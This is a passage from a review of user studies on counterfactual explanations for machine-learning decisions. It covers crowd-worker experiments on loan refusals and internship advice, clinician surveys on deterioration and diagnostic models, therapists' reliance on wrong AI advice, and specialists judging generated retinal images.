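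A margin is more useful for advice than for explaining a past decision. A doctor who wants to know how close a patient came to a different classification needs a counterfactual near the boundary, because a larger change would make the case look clearer than it was. A lender could remove a borrower's need for a margin against retraining by honouring its original figure for a fixed period, as Wachter and colleagues suggest. The lender would then bear the cost if the original figure proved too low under its new model.

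## Experiments with people in the position of applicants or patients

The computer tests assume that people make exactly the changes a counterfactual describes. A refused applicant may instead misread the counterfactual, decide that the changes aren't worth the effort, or be unable to make them because of her circumstances. Researchers can only learn how often this happens by studying people, and few have done so. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested a specific property of a method.

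Different experiments measure whether people understand the model better, whether they like the explanation, whether they say they would act on it, or whether the plans they make would succeed. A good result on one of these measures is only weak evidence of a good result on the others. Most participants were crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They usually imagined that they had been refused something or were helping someone who had been.

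### Understanding a model's decisions

Warren and colleagues asked 127 crowd workers to predict the decisions of a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants predicted the app's decisions for 40 invented drinkers, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then for another 40 without seeing the answers. In the first round, 41 participants also saw a counterfactual with each answer, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another 43 saw a causal explanation (John was over the limit because he drank four units), and the remaining 43 saw only the decision.

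Counterfactual explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the app. Over the two rounds, the counterfactual group got 63.6% of the answers right, the causal group 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. The difference between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was statistically significant, but it amounts to fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The causal group didn't differ clearly from either of the others.

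Participants rated counterfactuals clearly higher than causal explanations for satisfaction and trust, although they predicted the app's decisions about equally well with either. Average satisfaction was 27.8 points for counterfactuals, 22.8 for causal explanations and 25.9 for the decision alone, and the results for trust were similar. Counterfactuals also scored higher than no explanation on both ratings, but those differences could be due to chance.

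Participants improved between the first and second rounds on questions about sex and stomach fullness, which had two possible values each, but not on questions about units, weight or drinking time. This happened whichever explanation they had seen. Counterfactuals for loans mostly concern numbers, such as income or credit use, so borrowers may find them harder to learn from than counterfactuals about yes-or-no features.

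Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. It tested contrastive explanations, which are similar to counterfactuals and show why the app gave one answer instead of another. Some participants were given explanations in the form of rules, some were given examples, and a control group was given neither. The people given rules were better at identifying the feature that had decided the advice, and said they understood the system better than the control group did. But neither kind of explanation made people better at predicting the app's advice, and participants tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. This is worrying because a patient choosing an insulin dose could feel better informed without being any more likely to notice a mistake.

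### Single values, ranges and several options

A counterfactual normally gives one value for each feature, such as an income of $55,000. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand a loan refusal better when they see a range of acceptable values instead. Their model approves any application in which every feature is within its range. They trained it on a public loan dataset with four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the size of the loan and its term.

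The 252 participants, all crowd workers in the United States, imagined that a lender had refused their applications. Of the participants, 127 saw ranges and 125 saw single values, presented as a table, as a sentence or on number lines. Each participant answered 12 questions of three kinds. In one kind, they identified which of three changes was most likely to lead to approval. In another, they predicted what the lender would decide about an altered application. In the third, they read about an approved application and identified the feature most likely to lead to a refusal if it changed slightly.

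People who saw ranges answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. They also rated their own understanding higher (18.3 against 13.5 out of 25), were more confident, and reported more satisfaction and trust. The layout made no clear difference to understanding, but people who saw number lines took about 6 minutes on average, while those who read sentences took about 8.

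Participants' comments help to explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 judged an application by how close it was to the suggested values. This is unreliable because a close application can be on the wrong side of the threshold. If the lender in the earlier example says that $55,000 would have been enough, an applicant with an income of $54,000 is close but would still be refused, while one with $80,000 is far away but would be approved. Of the 127 people who saw ranges, 59 checked whether each value was within its limits.

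The test somewhat favoured ranges, because a single acceptable value doesn't show how far a feature can move before the decision changes. People who saw only single values therefore had to guess the answers to some of the questions. The result shows that people can use the extra information in a range, but not that they misunderstand single values. Every participant received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a single-value counterfactual is better than no explanation. A lender could expect a similar benefit only if its ranges were reliable. VanNostrand and colleagues used a method that guarantees approval anywhere within the ranges, but some other methods don't.

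Of the 252 participants, 69 questioned why the explanation had suggested those particular values. Some of the suggestions seemed backwards, such as requesting a larger loan to get approval. A lender might have a sensible reason for this, such as making no profit on very small loans, but the counterfactual doesn't include it. A few participants suspected that the lender was predatory. Most of the 69 understood what they were supposed to change, so a clearer layout wouldn't have helped them.

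According to VanNostrand and colleagues, Bove and colleagues (2023) found that people understood a loan decision better, and felt that they did, when they saw several counterfactuals on cards instead of one. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. Plausibility may matter more for a loan, where people know which incomes are realistic, than for an unfamiliar game.

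### Planning a second application

Understanding the model is useful to a refused applicant only if it helps her get accepted. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) compared counterfactuals with reason codes by this standard in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Barocas and colleagues had warned that a counterfactual may be unsuitable because of circumstances the lender doesn't know about, so the researchers built such a circumstance into the task.

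Participants played career counsellors advising college students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. Each student's CV listed four skills, each with zero to five stars. The hiring manager explained the decision with either a counterfactual (the most similar CV that the model would have accepted) or reason codes (the three most important skills, in order). The participant then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star to a skill.

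The plan had to get the student hired as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and 1 cent for one that took three. The model did not use information about the timetable or the rent. In some tasks, the courses in the counterfactual fitted into two semesters. In others, they took three, although a different plan took two.

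The researchers' model gave the four skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an invented case shows how a clash could arise. Suppose a student's score is 2.1 points too low, and the college offers at most one course per skill in any semester. The counterfactual is two courses in the top skill and one in the second, which adds 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. If the college teaches the top skill only in the second and third semesters, she can't finish these courses until the end of the third. But one course in the top skill, two in the second and one in the third would also add 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.1, and she could finish them in two semesters. The counsellor can't confirm from the reason codes that this plan will work, but their ranking of the skills makes it a sensible guess.

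In each of Upadhyay and colleagues' three experiments, every participant used both kinds of explanation. The table shows the results for the 100, 100 and 102 people who passed the attention checks. The semester columns count only successful plans. In the third experiment, "partly fits" means that one of the two counterfactuals fitted into two semesters and the other took three.

| Experiment and explanation | Students hired | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, partly fits | Semesters, timetable clashes | Participants who preferred it |
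|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1: Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2: Attribution explanation | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2: Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3: Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3: Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 25% |

The researchers had expected counterfactuals to get more students hired, partly because Celar and Byrne had found that they led to better decisions than causal explanations in the blood-alcohol task. In the first experiment, there was no clear difference between the two hiring rates. But when the timetable clashed with the advice, counterfactuals led to much slower plans. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 with counterfactuals means that about nine in ten took three. With reason codes,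 about half did. If the hiring rates were the same under both timetables, about 8% of the plans based on counterfactuals got a student hired within two semesters when there was a clash, compared with about 41% of those based on reason codes.

Compared with reason codes, counterfactuals saved students 0.08 semesters when the timetable fitted but added 0.43 when it clashed. Reason codes would therefore save time on average if more than about 16% of students faced a clash like this one. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that clashes are the more realistic case because no model can account for everything that matters to a person. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often real advice conflicts with people's circumstances as badly as it did in this experiment.

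Participants' comments suggest why the counterfactuals slowed them down. Most people given one followed it closely and focused on getting the student hired, while those given reason codes mentioned time more often. Following the counterfactual could be reasonable, because it was the only plan they knew would work. The tiny bonuses favoured taking a risk, since a 5-cent plan with more than a one-in-five chance of success was worth more on average than a certain 1 cent. But a real student who desperately needed an internship might prefer certainty, even if it took another semester.

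The second experiment replaced counterfactuals with attribution explanations, which showed the importance of each of the four skills by the length of a bar. These explanations didn't clearly increase the number of students hired, and plans took slightly longer when the timetable clashed. Some participants saw a long bar for the top skill and chose more courses in it, even though that meant waiting.

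In the third experiment, two counterfactuals raised the hiring rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for reason codes. They also led to faster plans when one of the two fitted the timetable. When neither did, nearly all the successful plans took three semesters. Two counterfactuals are therefore better if getting hired matters most. Reason codes are better if a delay would do serious harm and the lender or employer probably doesn't know about important obstacles.

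Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, by about three to one. They praised counterfactuals for being specific and giving exact numbers. A minority preferred reason codes because the codes felt more like advice and left them more choice. A lender that chose explanations by asking customers which they liked would pick counterfactuals without noticing the delays.

The reason codes in these experiments may also have been more useful for planning than those in an American credit refusal. The researchers ranked the skills by their weights in the model, so an extra star always counted most in the top skill. A lender may instead list first the factor on which the applicant falls furthest behind, even if a different change would raise her score more for the same effort.

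### What people say they would do

Counterfactual methods favour small changes partly on the assumption that people prefer them. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income, and gave details such as their education, position, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later, they all received a refusal and five plans based on their details.

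Each plan compared the participant with someone from a pool of 4,057 people whose income was high enough for the loan. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. The researchers measured the distance by the number of features that changed and by the total size of the changes after scaling.

Neither measure predicted whether people found a plan reasonable. Some rejected very small changes as an explanation. One participant responded "That's it?" to a plan in which the difference was a university degree instead of a junior college one. Another gave the highest rating to a plan that involved rising from ordinary employee to company president, because the two careers were so different.

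Distance partly predicted willingness to act. People were less willing to carry out plans that asked for larger changes, but beyond a certain point their willingness levelled off. Adding a safety margin in case the model is retrained makes the changes larger, so it may make people less willing to follow the advice.

The finding about reasonableness is harder to interpret. The imaginary lender refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, but the researchers left income out of the plans so that it wouldn't appear in every one of them. Someone who worked two more hours a day from home, as one plan suggested, would still have been refused unless her income also rose. People who doubted that such a small difference explained the refusal were right. The result doesn't show that they would also have doubted a small change that did reverse the decision.

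In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) studied whether a distance that reflects each person's own sense of effort predicts choices better than the ordinary distance. They first showed 20 crowd workers pairs of plans for getting a loan and asked them to choose one plan from each pair. One plan was closer by the ordinary distance, and the other was closer by a distance that gave more weight to features the researchers thought were harder to change. Participants chose the plan that was closer by the ordinary distance about 64% of the time, so it predicted their choices better than the distance based on the researchers' guesses about effort. Participants also disagreed about which features were hardest to change. One ranked education as the hardest, while another ranked it in the middle.

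In the main study, 41 people took part in two interviews of about an hour each. The researchers had recruited them through student mailing lists, personal contacts and social media. In the first interview, each participant chose between two plans in 25 imaginary loan refusals. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then used these choices to estimate how willing the person was to change each feature. If the estimates for two features are β₁ and β₂, the model predicts that the person will prefer to change the first with probability

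e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + e^β₂)

With estimates of 1 and 0, the probability is about 73%. Features with lower estimates get higher weights w in a personal distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of wₖ · |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here a feature's range is its highest value minus its lowest. The refused applicant could qualify with $10,000 more in income or by lowering her credit use from 40% to 27% of her limit. If the range is $100,000 for income and 100 percentage points for credit use, the unweighted distances are 0.10 and 0.13, so a program would recommend the higher income. If she finds income twice as hard to change, the weighted distances are 0.20 and 0.13, and the program would recommend paying down her cards.

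In the second interview, participants compared a plan that was nearest by the ordinary distance with one that was nearer by their personal distance. They chose the personal one 80.2% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 chose it in fewer than half of the cases. Participants also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One said he could not realistically raise his income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Participants chose round and exact figures about equally often.

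Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the personal weights into a model of how people choose. It discards any plan that exceeds one of the person's limits and then picks the nearest of the rest. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84.4%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The cases also came from the study that the researchers had used to design the model. The 80.2% figure is stronger evidence that personal preferences matter, because the researchers estimated each person's weights from the first interview and tested them in the second.

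*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a web tool of the same name that lets people adjust the advice themselves, which is quicker for lenders that may not have two hours to interview each applicant. The tool first offers five plans. Users can mark how hard each feature would be to change, set acceptable limits and choose how many features a plan may change. The tool then produces new plans to match. The researchers tested it with 41 crowd workers who pretended to be rejected loan applicants and looked for a plan they would be happy with.

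Of these participants, 33 chose a plan that reflected their own settings, and eight chose one of the original five. The participants took an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds, and typically saw about 15 plans. Their settings varied widely. For six of the chosen plans, the participant had marked the loan amount as very easy to change, and for nine as impossible to change. The study had no control group, and the share who chose personal plans was not much higher than random choice would produce. If people had picked at random from 15 plans, about two thirds would have chosen one of the ten personal ones, compared with the 80% who did.

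Although the task didn't require it, 32 of the 41 participants used the tool to try different values and see how the decision would change. About 60% of the features they tried were not in the plan they were looking at. This supports the proposals by Huang and Grote and by Freiesleben and colleagues to let applicants query the model themselves. Trying different values also exposed oddities in the model. Seven people reported strange advice, such as a plan that would have secured approval by asking for an extra $13.

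Limiting advice to the features a person can change can leave them with no usable advice. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, using simulated loan applicants with randomly generated preferences. When applicants could change all four of the features that a person might in principle change, an exhaustive search found plausible plans for getting a loan for 95.9% of them. That share fell to 79.6% with three changeable features, 53.9% with two and 22.0% with one. A faster method based on a trained neural network found valid plans for 83.6% of applicants with one changeable feature, but only about a quarter of the profiles it recommended were plausible.

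Budde and colleagues suggest asking applicants which features they can't change before calculating any advice. The lender would then avoid recommending a higher income to someone whose income is fixed, but it would have to tell some applicants that it has no realistic advice for them. A standard counterfactual can hide this problem by recommending something they can't do. Because the preferences were simulated, the percentages don't show how many real borrowers would be in this position. The researchers also found that accounting for personal limits can reveal differences between social groups in how difficult or realistic the advice is. Auditors would miss these differences if they assumed that everyone could change the same things.

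### Crowd workers in place of borrowers and patients

The results on understanding probably apply to real borrowers better than those on preferences or intentions. A borrower who reads a range has the same information as a crowd worker who reads it, and is likely to check her income against it in much the same way. She might score lower, though. Wang and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and more educated than the average internet user. Researchers also exclude people who do badly on preliminary checks, but a lender would have to explain its decisions to such people too. The GAM Coach study left out nine of its 50 recruits because they answered fewer than four of eight questions about a tutorial correctly.

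What people say they would do is weaker evidence. Participants who marked a smaller loan as "very easy" weren't buying a car, so they didn't have to manage with less money. The participants in the Japanese study were the closest to real applicants, because they were interested in a loan and received plans based on their own details, but the application was imaginary and they couldn't act on the advice. None of the studies of preferences followed anyone who tried to earn more, save more or pay down a card, so they can't show how many would have kept it up long enough to qualify.

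Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not the people facing refusal, but argue that their negative result should still concern lenders. They reason that real applicants face unknown circumstances beyond a timetable, so counterfactuals that fail in a simple task could also fail in real life. This is convincing evidence that such failures can happen, but it doesn't establish how long the delays would be. A borrower knows about her childcare or rent without reading about them in instructions. She may also have weeks to think and can ask the lender or a friend for help. But she may be frightened or short of time, and one failed application could cost her much more than a 5-cent bonus.

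These experiments provide even less evidence about patients. The people in the blood-alcohol experiment judged strangers, not their own health. A patient with diabetes makes similar decisions every day, can see how her glucose responds, and may be harmed by a wrong dose. She might therefore learn more from the explanations than a participant does in half an hour, or she might stop reading them. The loan, internship and alcohol studies also described each person with a few single values, so they don't show whether a patient could understand a changed glucose curve.

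A lender could test counterfactuals on real applicants while still telling them everything the law requires. It could send all refused applicants their reason codes, add a counterfactual for a randomly chosen half, and compare how many in each group reapplied, got a loan and repaid it.

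## Experiments with clinicians and lending staff

Doctors and loan officers who get advice from a model have to decide whether to follow it. An explanation can help by giving them a reason to reject wrong advice. It can also do harm, because people may find advice more convincing when it comes with an explanation. This can lead to over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of a model may reduce over-reliance but also lead them to reject more correct advice.

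To measure both mistakes, researchers need to include some cases where the model is right and some where it is wrong, and record what people decide. Several of the studies below only asked professionals for their opinions, which is easier.

### Hospital staff and a deterioration model

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 clinicians at two American university health systems to compare counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation. The group consisted of 21 nurses, 17 physicians (11 of them still in training) and one person who didn't state a role. Another 23 people started the survey, which took 48 minutes on average, but didn't finish it, so the results may leave out some people who found the explanations tedious or confusing.

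The model was a neural network that estimates how likely a patient on an ordinary ward is to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It is similar to a system already in clinical use. Brown and colleagues trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions, using 55 features, including vital signs and laboratory results recorded over time. For the survey, they took five real patients whom the model rated as high-risk and altered some of their readings to raise the risk further. A physician on the team checked that the resulting synthetic cases were realistic and looked high-risk.

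Participants first saw a table of a patient's readings and ranked the five features they thought best showed that the patient was in danger. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each one. The attribution explanation showed how much each reading had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction high. One rule included a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. The counterfactual came from CoMTE, which replaces whole channels with those of another patient. In one example, the model would no longer have placed the patient in the riskiest 5% if her heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply had been lower and her blood pressure higher. Dotted red lines showed the changed values alongside the real ones.

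The table gives the average results. For the rows on trust, understanding and influence, participants rated their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
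| Features moved in the ranking, per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| It influenced which features I thought important (asked at the end) | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Written comments that were purely positive | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

Counterfactuals increased trust only slightly, with an average rating of 0.37, which is closer to "neutral" than to "agree somewhat". Attribution explanations scored higher on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant when participants rated explanations case by case. When participants rated each kind of explanation in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. The self-reported influence of counterfactuals, at 0.21, was not significantly different from zero (P = .16). Participants' written comments were much less favourable, and 15 of the 23 on counterfactuals were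 purely negative.

The ranking task probably favoured attribution explanations. Participants had to rank five features, and the attribution explanation gave scores for at least five. The counterfactual showed an average of 3.8 features and didn't indicate which mattered most, so a participant who agreed with all of it might still have had no reason to change her ranking.

The choice of threshold may also have made the counterfactuals less useful. A patient just below the riskiest 5% can still be at higher risk than 94% of patients, so the dotted lines didn't necessarily show what a healthy patient would look like. Brown and colleagues used one method for each kind of explanation, with its default settings, and acknowledge that their results may partly reflect those particular methods.

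Despite the negative comments, some participants still wanted counterfactuals. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted more than one kind of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attribution explanations. Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 to 1.89 during the survey, while nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians have more use for explanations because they diagnose patients and plan treatment, while nurses more often follow set protocols. They cite earlier research in which nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

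Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals use attribution explanations first and then add other kinds. That is a reasonable conclusion about what staff prefer, but the experiment provides no evidence about patient care. All five patients were high-risk and the model predicted this each time, so participants never had to reject a false alarm. They made no treatment decisions, and no ranking of the features counted as correct, so a revised ranking wasn't necessarily better. Brown and colleagues also warn that in earlier studies, explanations led to worse decisions when the model's prediction was wrong.

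### Therapists who received wrong advice

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested how people respond to wrong advice from an AI. Seven therapists, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. For each video, they judged how fully the person completed the movement and whether the person compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning sideways. Ten students with no experience of rehabilitation did the same task. The correct answers came from an expert therapist who had rated the videos earlier without AI.

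Participants gave their own assessment first, then saw a neural network's assessment and could change their answer. In one version of the system, an attribution explanation listed the three most important features of the movement, with a chart comparing the person's affected and unaffected sides. The other version added counterfactuals from DiCE to the same chart. One counterfactual stated in words how far two measurements of the shoulder and elbow would have to fall for the network to change its rating from a full range of motion to a limited one. Every participant assessed eight videos with each version. The researchers chose the videos so that the network was right about three of the eight and wrong about five.

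Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong advice by 21%. This figure is easy to misread because it represents 29 more correct decisions out of 136, counting videos with right advice as well as those with wrong advice. The table separates the two kinds, using the number of videos of each that participants assessed, and each of its figures compares the version with counterfactuals to the version without them.

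| Group | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | Fewer right suggestions accepted | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 5 of 56 |
| Students | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 24 of 80 |
| Everyone | 39 of 85 (46%) | 10 of 51 (20%) | 29 of 136 |

The students became better at telling right advice from wrong, because they rejected far more of the wrong suggestions and only a few more of the right ones. The therapists' rejection rate rose by nearly the same amount for right and wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy improved only because the researchers had given them more wrong suggestions than right ones.

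Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share e of its suggestions is wrong, and counterfactuals lower the acceptance of wrong suggestions by a and of right ones by b, the change in the share of correct decisions is:

e · a − (1 − e) · b

This is positive only if e is greater than b / (a + b). The break-even point is 0.29 / (0.31 + 0.29), or about 48%, for the therapists and about 19% for the students. Suppose a clinic's model were wrong about 20 of every 100 videos and therapists reacted as they did in the experiment. They would reject about 6 more of the wrong suggestions but about 23 more of the right ones, and so make 17 more mistakes overall. Therapists would probably come to trust a model that was usually right, so the real loss might be smaller. With only seven therapists, these rates are also very uncertain.

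Another result suggests that counterfactuals had a smaller effect than these counts imply. Participants gave their own assessments before seeing any advice, so Lee and Chew could measure how much worse participants did after seeing wrong advice. With the attribution explanation alone, F1 scores fell by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale for therapists and 18.0 for students. When the system added counterfactuals, the scores fell by 2.8 and 14.0 points. Counterfactuals therefore prevented a loss of about 6 points for therapists and 4 for students. An F1 score isn't the share of correct decisions, but a 4-point difference is hard to reconcile with students rejecting 56% more of the wrong suggestions. Part of the difference in the counts may have existed before the students saw any advice, for example because they judged one set of videos better than the other.

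Advice from both versions of the system also made people less accurate overall than they had been alone, apart from a marginal improvement among the therapists. This isn't surprising, since most of the advice was wrong. The counterfactuals reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't make the AI helpful, so a clinic with a model this poor would do better to stop using it.

Therapists also took longer with the counterfactuals, averaging 70 seconds per decision compared with 49 seconds without them. Participants found the version with counterfactuals less useful, more frustrating and more effort to use, and one therapist said that the text could be confusing. Participants rated their trust in this version at about 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the version without counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure an advantage because the network was right only 37.5% of the time. But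 the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals help people estimate a model's accuracy, because people might have given a very accurate model the same rating if they found its explanations confusing.

### Trust and good decisions

Brown and colleagues found that clinicians valued counterfactuals less than attribution explanations, while Lee and Chew found that adding counterfactuals led to better decisions. These findings can both be true because the experiments measured different things. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, hospital staff reported how much they trusted and valued explanations of alerts that all appeared justified. In Lee and Chew's, therapists and students had to decide whether to accept advice that was usually wrong. People trusted the model less with counterfactuals in both experiments.

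Lower trust helps staff reject wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. A hospital whose staff ignore accurate alerts might therefore have good reason to choose the attribution explanations that Brown and colleagues recommend, while one whose staff accept a model's mistakes too readily has more reason to try counterfactuals. Neither experiment shows how to reduce one of these problems without worsening the other.

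*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. It cites an experiment in which, when the AI's predictions were wrong, people made the best decisions with the kinds of help they liked and trusted least. It also describes a study of brain imaging in which fluent written reasons from GPT-4, an older language model, led readers to defer to wrong recommendations. Counterfactuals could have the same effect, especially if they look as polished as a real patient's record.

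The critique recommends making people check the advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong, instead of relying on explanations alone. Lee and Chew hoped counterfactuals would have a similar effect, because a therapist who reads what would change the rating has to consider whether another rating is possible. But both versions of their system already made people commit to their own assessment before seeing the advice. The version with counterfactuals also contained more text, which might have slowed people down and made them more careful whatever the text was about. To separate these effects, researchers would need a third version with equally long text that isn't a counterfactual.

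It may also matter whether a counterfactual gives a range of values or a single value. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by how often people relied on the AI, not by asking them about it. Compared with no explanation, ranges significantly increased reliance, while single values did not. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid important features from participants. In the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, ranges also helped people understand a loan refusal better. For a professional using a model, however, greater reliance is an improvement only if it comes mainly from accepting good advice.

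### What clinicians ask for

Before designing explanations for a diagnostic system, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (*Human-centered XAI*, 2021) asked six experienced Dutch paediatricians what they would want to know. The paediatricians read about a fictional seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and all six thought ADHD the most likely diagnosis. They then imagined two situations, one in which a computer system agreed with them and one in which it found nothing abnormal. For each, they rated the importance of 20 kinds of information from 1 to 5.

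The paediatricians rated a basic counterfactual question, what the diagnosis would have been if one feature had been different, among the least important items. Its median rating was 3 ("somewhat important") or lower in at least one of the two situations. They gave higher ratings to knowing the value at which a feature would have changed the diagnosis. They gave the highest ratings to the evidence for and against the diagnosis, other possible diagnoses, the system's certainty and its performance on similar cases.

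One of the top-rated items, what further information would make the system more certain, was also a kind of counterfactual. A paediatrician can act on the answer by ordering a test or asking the child's teacher another question. Learning that Miriam would have had a different diagnosis with a longer attention span gives the paediatrician nothing new to do. Standard counterfactual methods change values already in the record, so they don't show what missing information would reduce the system's uncertainty.

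These ratings describe what six paediatricians expected to find useful before they had used such a system. Their opinions varied widely, and every kind of information received the top rating from at least one of them. For explaining their own diagnosis to colleagues and parents, one gave the counterfactual items a median rating of 4 and another a median of 2. All six expected to need less explanation, and so to want different information, once they knew the system well. A single survey or short experiment can't show how these needs change.

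Perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery and have to watch several monitors for hours, have even less time for explanations. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, worked with eight of them to design a screen for AI advice. Four of the eight compared three ways of explaining a recommendation: a decision tree of yes-or-no questions leading to the recommended action, a table of the probability of each possible action, and a counterfactual, which was a short text describing how the situation would have to differ for another action to be appropriate.

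The perfusionists preferred the decision tree. One said it let them construct a decision independently. A tree can also contain counterfactual information, since a reader can follow the other branch to see what would have led to a different recommendation. The tree showed several alternatives in a diagram, while the counterfactual gave one in a paragraph, so the perfusionists may have preferred the tree's layout as much as its type of explanation. Lee and Chew also presented their counterfactuals as text and compared them with a chart, and they suggest that a visual format might have made the counterfactuals easier to use.

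In the perfusion study, experts on the research team, not an AI, wrote the recommendations and explanations, using past operations and their own clinical knowledge. Five perfusionists later tested a working version of the screen and completed 84% of the assigned tasks without help. However, that version included only decision trees, and the tasks measured whether people could operate the screen. Seelam and colleagues did not test whether any kind of explanation helped perfusionists make better decisions or notice bad recommendations. Participants insisted that they should be free to ignore the AI, because they might not have time to respond to it during an operation.

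### Generated pictures that specialists can't identify

Researchers can test whether a counterfactual medical image looks real by mixing it with real images and asking specialists to find it. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, did this with photographs of the retina. Their program can add signs of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) to a healthy person's photograph or remove them from a patient's. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. A classifier steers each step towards the desired diagnosis, and a penalty keeps the result close to the original photograph.

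Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers viewed sets of three photographs, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds per set and then tried to pick the generated one. They chose correctly 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists were right about 90% of the time with counterfactuals from an older method, which tended to cover damaged areas with unnatural-looking blood vessels.

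The researchers also tested whether the changes made medical sense. Five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed retinopathy serious enough to refer the patient. They gave the expected answer for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. This suggests the added damage looked like disease to specialists. But the sample was too small to rule out a considerable difference, and the researchers used only generated photographs that most participants had mistaken for real ones.

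The method was less convincing on cross-sectional scans of the retina, where specialists identified the generated scans more often than by guessing, although Ilanchezian and colleagues describe the scans as realistic. The program may need further work for each type of image before doctors see its results.

A realistic picture may still explain the classifier poorly. The diffusion model had learned from real photographs what healthy and diseased retinas look like, so it could add or remove signs of disease that the classifier hardly used. In one comparison, it removed damage even with only weak guidance from an ordinary classifier. A doctor who sees the damage disappear might therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier had based its diagnosis on it.

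Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using the pictures to train doctors and educate patients, but they did not test whether the pictures helped anyone learn or diagnose more accurately. Realistic pictures could even increase over-reliance if they make a wrong diagnosis look more plausible. Visible faults can be useful warnings. For example, the clinicians who rated UniCoMTE's heart traces objected to a counterfactual copied from a faulty recording.

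### Lay people in the role of loan officers

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, studied loan approval decisions with lay people instead of lending staff. The 288 participants, recruited through Prolific, had little experience of approving loans and rated their familiarity at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Each participant accepted or rejected eight applications, after eight practice rounds in which they learned the right answers. Each correct decision in the main round earned them an extra 12 pence.

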